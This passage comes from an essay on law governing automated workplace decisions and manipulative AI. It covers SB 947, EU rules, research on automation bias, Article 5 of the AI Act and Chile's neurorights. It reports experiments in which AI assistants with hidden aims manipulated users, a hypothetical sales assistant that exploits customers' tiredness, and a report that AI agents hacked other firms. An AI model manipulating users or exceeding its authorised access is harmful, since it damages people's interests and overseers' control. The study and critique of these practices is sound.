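The June version of the bill was stronger and would have required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" before an employer could act on a score, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for state legislators. It also protected independent contractors, which is how California usually classifies app drivers, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed an early provision letting workers sue for damages. Later versions replaced "worker" with "employee" and allowed the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it.

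The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and its coalition argued that employers should be free to use the software but should need independent corroboration to fire someone. The coalition cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a website that helps people write CVs, so the figures are rough at best. The federation declared victory when Newsom signed the bill (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), although the final text no longer guarantees that the corroboration is independent.

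A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill covered low-risk tools and businesses of every size, and that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation. It also argued that the bill would discourage tools that can reduce bias in human decisions. The objection about litigation is weaker now that workers can't sue. The objection about bias deserves more attention, because a manager who dismisses people without using software owes them nothing under SB 947. An employer could therefore respond to the law by relying more on instinct and less on data, which would not obviously make dismissals fairer.

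Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, partly because it required employers to give notice about "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 dropped the advance notice requirement, so workers learn about the software only after an employer has used it in a decision against them.

### Two European rules

The European Union has gone further for people who work through apps. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive says that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The rule covers the self-employed as well as employees, and it applies regardless of how much the decision relies on software. If an automated system made or supported such a decision, the platform must also give written reasons by the day it takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The requirements for reasons and review don't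 cover people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

The directive doesn't define a decision taken by a human, just as SB 947 doesn't define corroboration. The directive does require platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining those staff for doing so. This protection covers people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but it is unclear from the text whether it also covers an employee who only decides individual suspensions. Data protection authorities can fine platforms up to the same maximum that applied to Uber.

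Most of this is not yet in force. A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) noted in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that France was still drafting its legislation. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law, so for now Karim, who drives in Lyon, has to rely on Article 22.

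Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it. High-risk systems include those that employers use to monitor staff or decide on dismissals. But Article 14 only guarantees that somebody *can* override the software, so an employer could comply even if no manager ever did.

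The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from faces or other physical traits. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act. Uber also had a two-person rule in Kraków, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal still wanted evidence that the rule made a difference.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, under which the rules for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private warehouse that installs its software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design might never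 have to comply.

| | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees in California | People working through digital platforms | People affected by high-risk AI |
| What a human must do | Corroborate the output, if it is the primary basis | Take the decision | Be able to override or stop the system |
| Demands on the human | None specified | Competence, training and authority, for those overseeing the system | Competence, training and authority, under Article 26 |
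| Start | July 2027 | December 2026, but only four countries were on time | December 2027 for employment systems |

### How well people check machines

All three laws rely on human reviewers to notice when a machine's output is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether people do this since the 1990s, mostly with discouraging results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to catch, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce.

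Professionals make the same mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Doctors at every level of experience got about 80% of the scans right when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only 46%.

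A 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, is closer to the decisions SB 947 covers. It had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. These were volunteers with no stake in the hire, and a manager who has to work with the new employee may judge the candidates more carefully. But in Anthropic's 2026 coding experiment, professional testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as the session went on.

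In three Dutch experiments, the last with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found people no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Kentucky's judges also often overrode the risk scores they were given. The Dutch result is still compatible with people checking algorithms poorly, since they may defer to any ready-made verdict, whether it comes from software or a person. If so, a second employee who sees the first one's approval would add little.

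Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to solve this. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that people pay too little attention to automation mainly when they have several tasks to attend to at once. It also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If that is right, a smaller workload will help overseers more than the awareness of the bias that Article 14 aims for.

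### The case against relying on a human

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion from this research. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that because the policies promise protection, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and harder for anyone to object. A vendor whose tool is inaccurate can point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors.

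Amazon provides an example from outside government. According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for the company wrote in 2018 that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity, without input from supervisors. At one Baltimore warehouse, about 300 full-time workers out of some 2,500 had lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon denied that software fired people and said supervisors could override the process. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how often supervisors did so or what they looked at before deciding.

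Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a say. Under this standard, Rosa's warehouse would have to test whether its managers catch false flags before it could fire anyone over a flag. The standard is demanding, and it is a poor substitute for a hearing in cases the test didn't cover. But Green's criticism seems right about SB 947, which requires an employer to supply a reviewer without requiring any evidence that the reviewer can find mistakes.

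Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe the mistake behind many such laws in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Engineers used to divide work with lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA. Lawmakers fall into the MABA-MABA trap when they assume that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both, although they can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. In Rosa's case, the manager could slow the software down without correcting it, or add her own prejudices to its faulty data. Her one advantage over the software is that she knows the warehouse, but the flags come too fast for her to use that knowledge.

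*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pairs tended to gain when the human was better at the task than the AI and lose when the AI was better. So it makes sense to build the review around what the manager knows that the software doesn't.

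Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide what the human is for. The human might correct errors, give reasons, treat the person affected with respect, take responsibility or slow things down, and each job needs a different set-up. Correcting errors takes time and information, while treating Rosa with respect would at least involve talking to her. SB 947 seems intended to correct errors, since it forbids the employer to use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, but it doesn't provide the time or information needed to find them.

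### Thirty-six seconds each

Suppose Rosa's software flags 200 workers and her manager has two hours to review them. That leaves 36 seconds for each worker, enough to read a name, a score and a few lines of the log. The manager might notice that someone was on approved leave, if the screen shows it. She can formally refuse any flag, but she can't judge most of them in that time. Of the five conditions for a deliberate choice, she therefore lacks competence, through no fault of her own.

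The employer could change the review in several ways:

| Review | Workers | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 200 | 36 seconds | 2 hours |
| Fewer flags | 40 | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| All flags, with independent evidence | 200 | 10 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Fewer flags, with independent evidence | 40 | 10 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| The same, plus 20 unflagged workers and a judgement recorded first | 60 | 10 minutes | 10 hours |

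If the software flags only the 40 slowest workers instead of 200, the manager has five times as long to review each one. The extra time helps her catch mistakes that show up in the log, but it doesn't help Rosa, because a dead battery looks the same as idling there. The shorter list may also contain a larger share of mistakes than the original 200, since broken equipment tends to produce extreme readings.

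Independent evidence would help Rosa, and a manager needs only ten minutes to read a supervisor's notes and ask her what happened that day. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, this review costs about $10 per worker, while the penalty for a violation is $500. Counting only that penalty, an employer saves money by skipping the review if it expects to pay in fewer than one case in 50. Some employers will skip it, because the agency may choose not to enforce the law and workers can't sue.

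The manager could also record her own decision on each worker before seeing whether the software flagged them. The files she reviews would have to include some workers the software didn't flag, because otherwise she would know that every worker whose file she received had been flagged. Suppose she would dismiss 12 of the 40 flagged workers on their records alone, but dismisses 30 after seeing the flags. The flags have then led to 18 more dismissals, and the employer would have trouble denying that it relied on the software.

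Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't necessarily improve the final decision. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who committed to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. The method makes people more independent of the AI, which improves decisions only if they have useful knowledge of their own.

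### Blame without control

The manager with 36 seconds may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. The manager didn't choose the software, set the threshold or decide how many cases to review in an afternoon. But her name is on the corroboration, and if Rosa's story reaches a newspaper, the company can say that a manager failed to follow procedure.

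SB 947 makes the employer legally responsible rather than the individual reviewer, which limits the danger somewhat. It does much less about pressure inside the company. A manager may look soft for rejecting too many flags but is unlikely to hear complaints from above for confirming them all. The law forbids retaliation against employees who help to enforce it, and a manager who lost her job for rejecting flags could argue that this protects her. The European directive expressly protects the people who oversee a platform's systems, and California could easily copy that provision.

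Ben Wagner (2019) used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which humans rubber-stamp decisions that are otherwise fully automated. He observed that companies benefit from this arrangement because rules written for automated decisions then don't apply. SB 947 closes part of that gap because its duties apply when software is the primary basis for a decision, even if it isn't the only one.

### Signs of a real decision

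A court or inspector can't see into a reviewer's mind, but an employer's records can show a good deal about whether the review changes anything. Several measures would help, and most of them can mislead if used alone:

- Planted errors: the employer mixes some flags that it knows to be false into the pile and counts how many the reviewer rejects. This is the most direct test, since it measures the very thing the review is for.
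- Override rate: if a reviewer has confirmed 5,000 flags in a row, either the software is superb or nobody is looking. But a healthy rate proves little. If 20 of 200 flags are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 20 at random has the same override rate as a perfect one, and on average catches two of the errors.
- Time spent: 36 seconds is too short to read a file, whatever the reviewer says about it. A long time may only mean that the file was open during lunch. It is more telling if reviewers spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones.
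- New evidence: the share of files that contain something the software didn't have, such as the worker's own account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for this in Uber's reviews.
- Changed judgements: how often reviewers who wrote down a view first abandoned it after seeing the output, and in which direction.
- Later reversals: how many confirmed dismissals collapse when a worker complains. This counts only the people who complain, so it will miss most mistakes.
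- Treatment of reviewers: whether those who override often get worse evaluations or fewer promotions than those who don't.

Neither SB 947 nor the directive requires companies to publish such figures. The directive does require platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, together with workers' representatives, who could ask for the figures. In California, the shifted burden of proof gives employers a reason to keep these records, because they have to show that a human really corroborated a dismissal, and a signed form may not be enough. Courts will decide that, and the first cases can't arise before the summer of 2027.

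## The European ban on manipulative AI

Karim and Rosa can point to a decision that somebody else made about them. But a company can also influence the decisions its customers make themselves, and a right to human review doesn't help with that. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the most harmful forms of such influence since February 2025. One prohibition covers manipulation and deception in general, and another covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, so a lot of manipulation remains lawful under the Act.

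### The conditions of the ban

In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. System: somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
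3. Distortion: the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. Harm: the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The system doesn't have to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people with these vulnerabilities already have a reduced ability to do so.

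The ban broadened during drafting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour. In June 2023 the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their aim. But it also raised the threshold from "harm" to "significant harm".

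The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| System | Could fall under the ban | Should stay outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | Pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water | Uses subliminal techniques to help users quit smoking |
| Mood detection | Secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers dearer products when they are likeliest to buy | Recommends songs that suit the listener's mood |
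| AI companion | Makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | Seems human and appealing without creating unhealthy dependency |
| Financial services | Aims predatory products at desperate people in poor areas | Uses a client's age or finances to protect vulnerable clients |
| Children's products | A toy that rewards children for climbing furniture | Games and apps that help children learn |

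The Commission describes the secret mood detection as manipulation, but the ban would still require significant harm. More surprisingly, the Commission accepts the use of a subliminal technique to help people quit smoking, because the benefit to health outweighs the discomfort. The technique bypasses the smoker's judgement, so quitting this way would hardly be a deliberate choice.

The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, are not binding. The Court of Justice has the final word, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

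### An assistant that waits until the customer is tired

Suppose Ines uses a shopping assistant in a furniture store's app. The assistant uses the time of day, her typing speed and her spelling mistakes to estimate how tired she is, and saves its most profitable offers for when the estimate is high. At 11:40 one night, after Ines has worked a double shift, it offers her a €2,400 sofa on credit. She buys it and regrets it the next morning.

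If the assistant learned from data how to estimate tiredness, it is clearly an AI system. A store that programmed its app to send offers after ten at night might escape the ban, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

Ines can see the offer, so it is unlike the Commission's typical examples of subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice. A better fit is "purposefully manipulative", the Commission's term for techniques that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. Tiredness is surely one of those. The store would answer that shops have always advertised when people are likely to buy. It would add that the Commission approves of software that detects drowsy drivers, but that software is meant to protect the driver, while the assistant uses Ines's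 tiredness to sell her a sofa.

Openness would be a better defence for the store. The Commission treats influence as persuasion when people know about it, get accurate information and can choose freely. The store would have a decent argument if the app had clearly told Ines that it used her tiredness to time offers and had let her switch this off, but a sentence deep in the terms of service shouldn't be enough.

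Someone would then have to show that the timing distorted decisions. The Commission thinks a likely effect is enough, and regulators can usually consider an average person in the targeted group instead of Ines herself. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the app delayed a random half of the offers until the next morning, but only the store could easily run it. If 90 of 1,000 customers bought after a night offer and 50 of 1,000 bought after a morning offer, the timing would account for about 40 of the 90 night sales.

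That would be good evidence about customers as a group but not about Ines, since more than half of the night buyers would probably have bought anyway. The store could also argue that people simply like shopping in the evening. To test that explanation, the experiment would need customers who were wide awake at 11:40. Even then, extra sales don't prove that people decided with less understanding, although a higher return rate among tired buyers would suggest it. A seller who deceives a customer's AI agent is even harder to catch, because the ban concerns distorted human behaviour.

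Ines's claim would most likely fail the Act's harm requirement. The Act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, refers to sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests. The Commission adds that the harm's severity, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people affected. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so Ines may lose little more than the time spent returning a sofa.

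One unwanted €30 lamp is not significant harm. Two a week would cost Ines €3,120 a year, which might be significant because cumulative effects count. If the assistant sells one unwanted lamp to each of 100,000 customers, they lose €3 million in total, but the ban may still not apply, because the Commission also requires the effect on each individual to be significant. Ines's claim is strongest if she was behind on her rent and the credit pushed her into serious debt.

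Ines can't rely on Article 5(1)(b) just because she was tired. The Commission excludes loneliness from the listed vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, and the same is true of tiredness. It would be different if the assistant singled out people deep in debt, which can count as a specific economic situation even if it is temporary. It might also be different if her exhaustion came from a disability that the system exploited. She would then not have to make the argument about informed decisions, but she would still have to make the one about harm.

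### Experiments on shifting decisions

The ban would have little purpose if AI couldn't change people's decisions. Experiments suggest it can, at least in the short run, but they differ in whether the AI did so by giving people reasons.

Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, which discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. The neutral assistant tried to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a worse option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. The researchers measured how often people moved towards the harmful options:

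| Decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The manipulative assistants raised the rate by 24 to 30 percentage points. Adding psychological tactics to their instructions made no clear difference, so a regulator who searched the instructions for known tactics could miss an assistant that works just as well without them. The study used prepared scenarios and averaged fewer than 80 people per assistant, and people may be more careful with their own money. The comparison group also matters, because more than a third of people moved towards a worse financial option even with the neutral assistant.

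Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers then compared people's views with those of a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had much less effect.

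The most persuasive models filled their conversations with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A person can examine a factual claim and reject it, so this looks like persuasion by reasons, but a voter who changes her mind because of an invented statistic has still been deceived. Under Article 5 this could count as a deceptive technique, although a changed opinion about bus fares, for example, would hardly be significant harm.

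Some influence gives people no argument to resist. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media on society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

A newer and broader Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, it did, and it was able to change their beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. If this holds outside the laboratory, evidence that a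 company used a banned technique won't show that the technique distorted anyone's decision, and a regulator will have to prove the two separately.

None of these studies measured the significant harm that Article 5 requires for its ban to apply. Researchers can't ethically use an assistant to push people into ruinous debt, so evidence about such harm will have to come from real products.

### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

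If the furniture store trains its assistant to maximise sales, the assistant may learn to wait for tired customers without anyone having planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine four features that a definition of manipulation might include:

- Incentive: influencing people in this way improves the system's score in training. The assistant has one, because tired customers buy more.
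- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions serve its objective.
- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: the influence leaves them worse off.

Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for what they build. They discuss ways to test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different results. In the store example, the test would be whether the assistant would stop waiting for late evenings if tired customers stopped buying more. If it would, the timing is part of a strategy, even if nobody wrote it down.

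Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in the definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers don't agree on how to measure a system's intent, so a definition that includes it is hard to apply, but one that leaves it out may cover accidents. For example, while the assistant is still trying out random times for its offers, it will sometimes make one to an exhausted customer, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation.

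Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness. The definition does not require intent. The argument for this is that the people who choose the data, train the model and run the product may each contribute to the effect, so an investigator who looks for one person with a manipulative plan may find nobody, even though the user was influenced.

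That account of where the danger comes from is persuasive, but as a legal test it would cover far too much, because hardly any user is fully aware of how a chatbot influences them. For example, it would cover a chatbot that makes someone slightly more polite by always being polite itself.

The Commission takes a middle position, citing Carroll and colleagues. Neither the provider nor the store has to intend any manipulation, and the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques by itself. But if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, the Commission wouldn't treat the technique as purposeful. This is sensible, though it stretches the meaning of "purposefully". The Commission also wants the prohibitions read narrowly because the fines are so high, and a court that took this seriously could decide that a technique is purposeful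 only if somebody intended it to manipulate.

Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But the Act's preamble extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't resist. Ines may know what the late offers are for and still give in at midnight. Calling that coercion would be odd, because she can close the app.

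Looking for a single definition may be a mistake. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, instead list five reasons why influence may be unethical: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (roughly, that the aims behind the influence come from outside the person). All five are arguably present in Ines's case. The assistant hides its timing, costs her money, takes advantage of a moment when she has less self-control, infers her condition from her typing, and serves the store's aims instead of hers. On this approach, the influence could be wrong for several of these reasons even if she returned the sofa. Under Article 5, the other reasons don't matter unless there is significant harm.

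### How much harm is enough

The main criticism of the ban is that its stated purpose is to protect autonomy, yet it permits systems that undermine autonomy as long as they do no significant damage to health or finances. It seems wrong to excuse such a system because it does only a little damage to each person. Carroll and colleagues also consider the possibility that even beneficial manipulation harms people by overriding their deliberation. If that kind of harm counted, the threshold would exempt few manipulative systems.

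The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would catch ordinary advertising. Much advertising appeals to envy, hunger or fear of missing out, and some of it makes people buy things they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Few people would want a bakery to risk such a fine because its app sent customers a picture of a croissant when they were likely to be hungry. Carroll and colleagues add that people may want to be influenced, for example by a system that gets them to study more mathematics.

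The threshold isn't the only thing that protects advertising, which weakens the reply. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices aren't manipulative in themselves. Even without the threshold, a regulator would have to prove that a system used a banned technique and materially distorted people's behaviour. The croissant example would be allowed on both grounds. Lawmakers have also written a prohibition in this area without a separate harm test. On 2 December 2026 the Act began to ban AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. In the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), this ban depends on consent, the system's purpose and whether the provider has adequate safeguards, and it doesn't require proof that the person pictured suffered significant harm.

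A better defence of the threshold is that other laws deal with lesser harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, and a practice can breach it just by being likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. Ines would have a much better chance with a complaint under consumer law. But the directive covers only dealings between traders and consumers. If an assistant steers someone's vote or turns her against her sister, nobody has sold her anything, and the harm may be impossible to quantify. The threshold therefore leaves its biggest gap outside shopping, where the objection about advertising hardly applies.

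### The rational customer

Bart van der Sloot, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, has a more basic objection. Much of modern law assumes that people are rational and autonomous, and will look after themselves if given enough information and control. In *Why the law needs a more realistic view of the human mind*, he argues that people are conflicted, dependent, emotional and often inconsistent, and that digital technology makes this worse. Lawmakers tend to respond to manipulation with more transparency and more individual rights, but he points out that these remedies depend on the capacities that the technology weakens.

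Article 5 avoids part of this criticism. Because it is a prohibition, it protects Ines without requiring her to read a notice or change a setting. It also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. The Commission cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that an average consumer may have cognitive biases.

The criticism has more force against the idea of an informed decision. According to the Commission, making one requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few people meet that standard when they buy a sofa, even when rested. The store could therefore argue that Ines wouldn't have made an informed decision in the morning either, so its timing had impaired nothing. Regulators can avoid this problem by comparing her decision with the one she would have made when rested, rather than with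 an ideal customer's.

Even this comparison depends on the rested Ines being the right one to ask. Van der Sloot observes that a person may disagree with both their past and future selves. Ines wants to save money when she is rested, but after a double shift she wants a comfortable place to collapse, and that desire isn't obviously less her own. Frankfurt would ask which desire she identifies with. She could answer in advance if the app let her rule out offers after ten at night, much as Leila could bar her agent from answering her family.

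Van der Sloot wants the law to keep autonomy as a value and to protect other things as well, including a person's interest in not knowing or not being confronted with something. His existing examples are the right not to know in medical law and the rules against unsolicited messages. The second kind of rule suits Ines's case rather well, because if the app couldn't approach her with offers she hadn't asked for, nobody would have to work out how well she reasons at midnight.

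### No cases yet, and two more laws on the way

No authority seems to have announced a fine or an order under either prohibition by early December 2026. The closest case is an inquiry unrelated to manipulation, which began to attract attention in October and is the subject of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

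The lack of cases doesn't mean that companies are obeying the ban. Anyone can complain to a national authority, but people rarely complain about influence they haven't noticed, and the store has the data that would prove it. An authority that does suspect manipulation may find consumer law easier to use. Official guidance also concentrates on extreme cases. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples such as chatbots that promote self-harm and systems that target older people with scams. Little in these examples applies to a company whose assistant only waits for customers to get tired.

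The planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update EU consumer law, would deal more directly with Ines's problem. The Commission's plans cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design, misleading influencer marketing, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, including negative mental states. Consumer law already forbids some of this in general terms, so the main gain would be specific rules that a regulator could apply without having to argue from general principles. For example, if a rule banned using signs of tiredness to time offers, nobody would have to decide whether buying a sofa counts as significant harm.

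The Commission held a public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act from July to October 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, and companies would probably get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to help anyone for several years.

Children may get a stricter rule under the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026 and which would also apply to general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh thinks this fills a gap, because the drafters of Article 5 weren't thinking of people who form relationships with chatbots. He also asks how a provider could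 test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A company might need years to learn whether its chatbot had made a child dependent.

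## Chile's neurorights and the proposed right to free will

Some scientists and lawyers want the law to recognize "neurorights", which are rights against technology that reads or alters mental processes. They want these rights to protect the mind more directly than the AI Act's ban on manipulation does. In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court applied the clause to a headband that records brain signals. The original proposal for neurorights also included a right to free will, which Chile left out.

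### From five rights to one clause

Five Chilean senators proposed the amendment in 2020. One of them, the doctor Guido Girardi, had started working in 2019 with Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist whose Neurorights Foundation campaigns for neurorights. According to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), the senators wanted to add five rights: to mental privacy, to identity and personal autonomy, to free will and self-determination, to fair access to cognitive enhancement, and to protection from biased algorithms. But legislators had trouble defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and they settled for a much narrower amendment.

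The clause Chile adopted requires science and technology to serve people and to respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it, but it does not mention free will.

The Senate passed the final text by 39 votes to none. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues suspect that this consensus hid a lack of real debate. They consider the clause redundant, because Chilean law already protected mental integrity, privacy and the subjects of medical research.

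### Girardi v Emotiv

Girardi had left the Senate by March 2022, when he received an Insight, a wireless headband from the San Francisco company Emotiv. Its sensors record the brain's electrical activity and yield data on the wearer's gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. He accepted Emotiv's terms when he opened an account and again when he linked the headband to it. He chose the free licence, so he couldn't export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. In court he argued that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and the sale of his brain data, and that Emotiv kept such data for research even after users closed their accounts.

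Emotiv answered that Girardi had consented and had never used his right to withdraw, and that the risks were hypothetical. It added that its research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law doesn't cover.

The Corte Suprema de Chile (2023) rejected that last argument on 9 August, relying on an older law that requires express and informed consent before research on humans. The court held that customers don't give such consent by accepting the terms of a device they have bought, because they have to know and approve the purpose of the research. This is the most useful part of the judgment, and it would apply equally to a company that studied its users' sleep or heart rate.

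The rest of the court's reasoning is weaker. The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity and privacy by selling the headband without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority, the Instituto de Salud Pública. But the institute had told the courts that the headband needed no authorisation. Only the customs service had wanted a certificate, and it couldn't find one. The court reasoned that the state must examine this kind of technology before allowing its sale. Belisario and colleagues object that the court never identified a law giving the institute that job.

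Girardi had also asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy and to stop sales in Chile until it did. The court ordered neither. It told Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to evaluate the headband and apply the law.

The new clause probably had little effect on the outcome. Data protection law already gave people a right to have their data deleted, and Belisario and colleagues think that law should have settled the case. They also say that the lawsuit was staged to win support for a pending bill, and that Girardi knew exactly what he was buying. The same could be said of many test cases, and it doesn't answer the complaint about consent, which is stronger for customers who know less than Girardi did.

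### What followed the judgment

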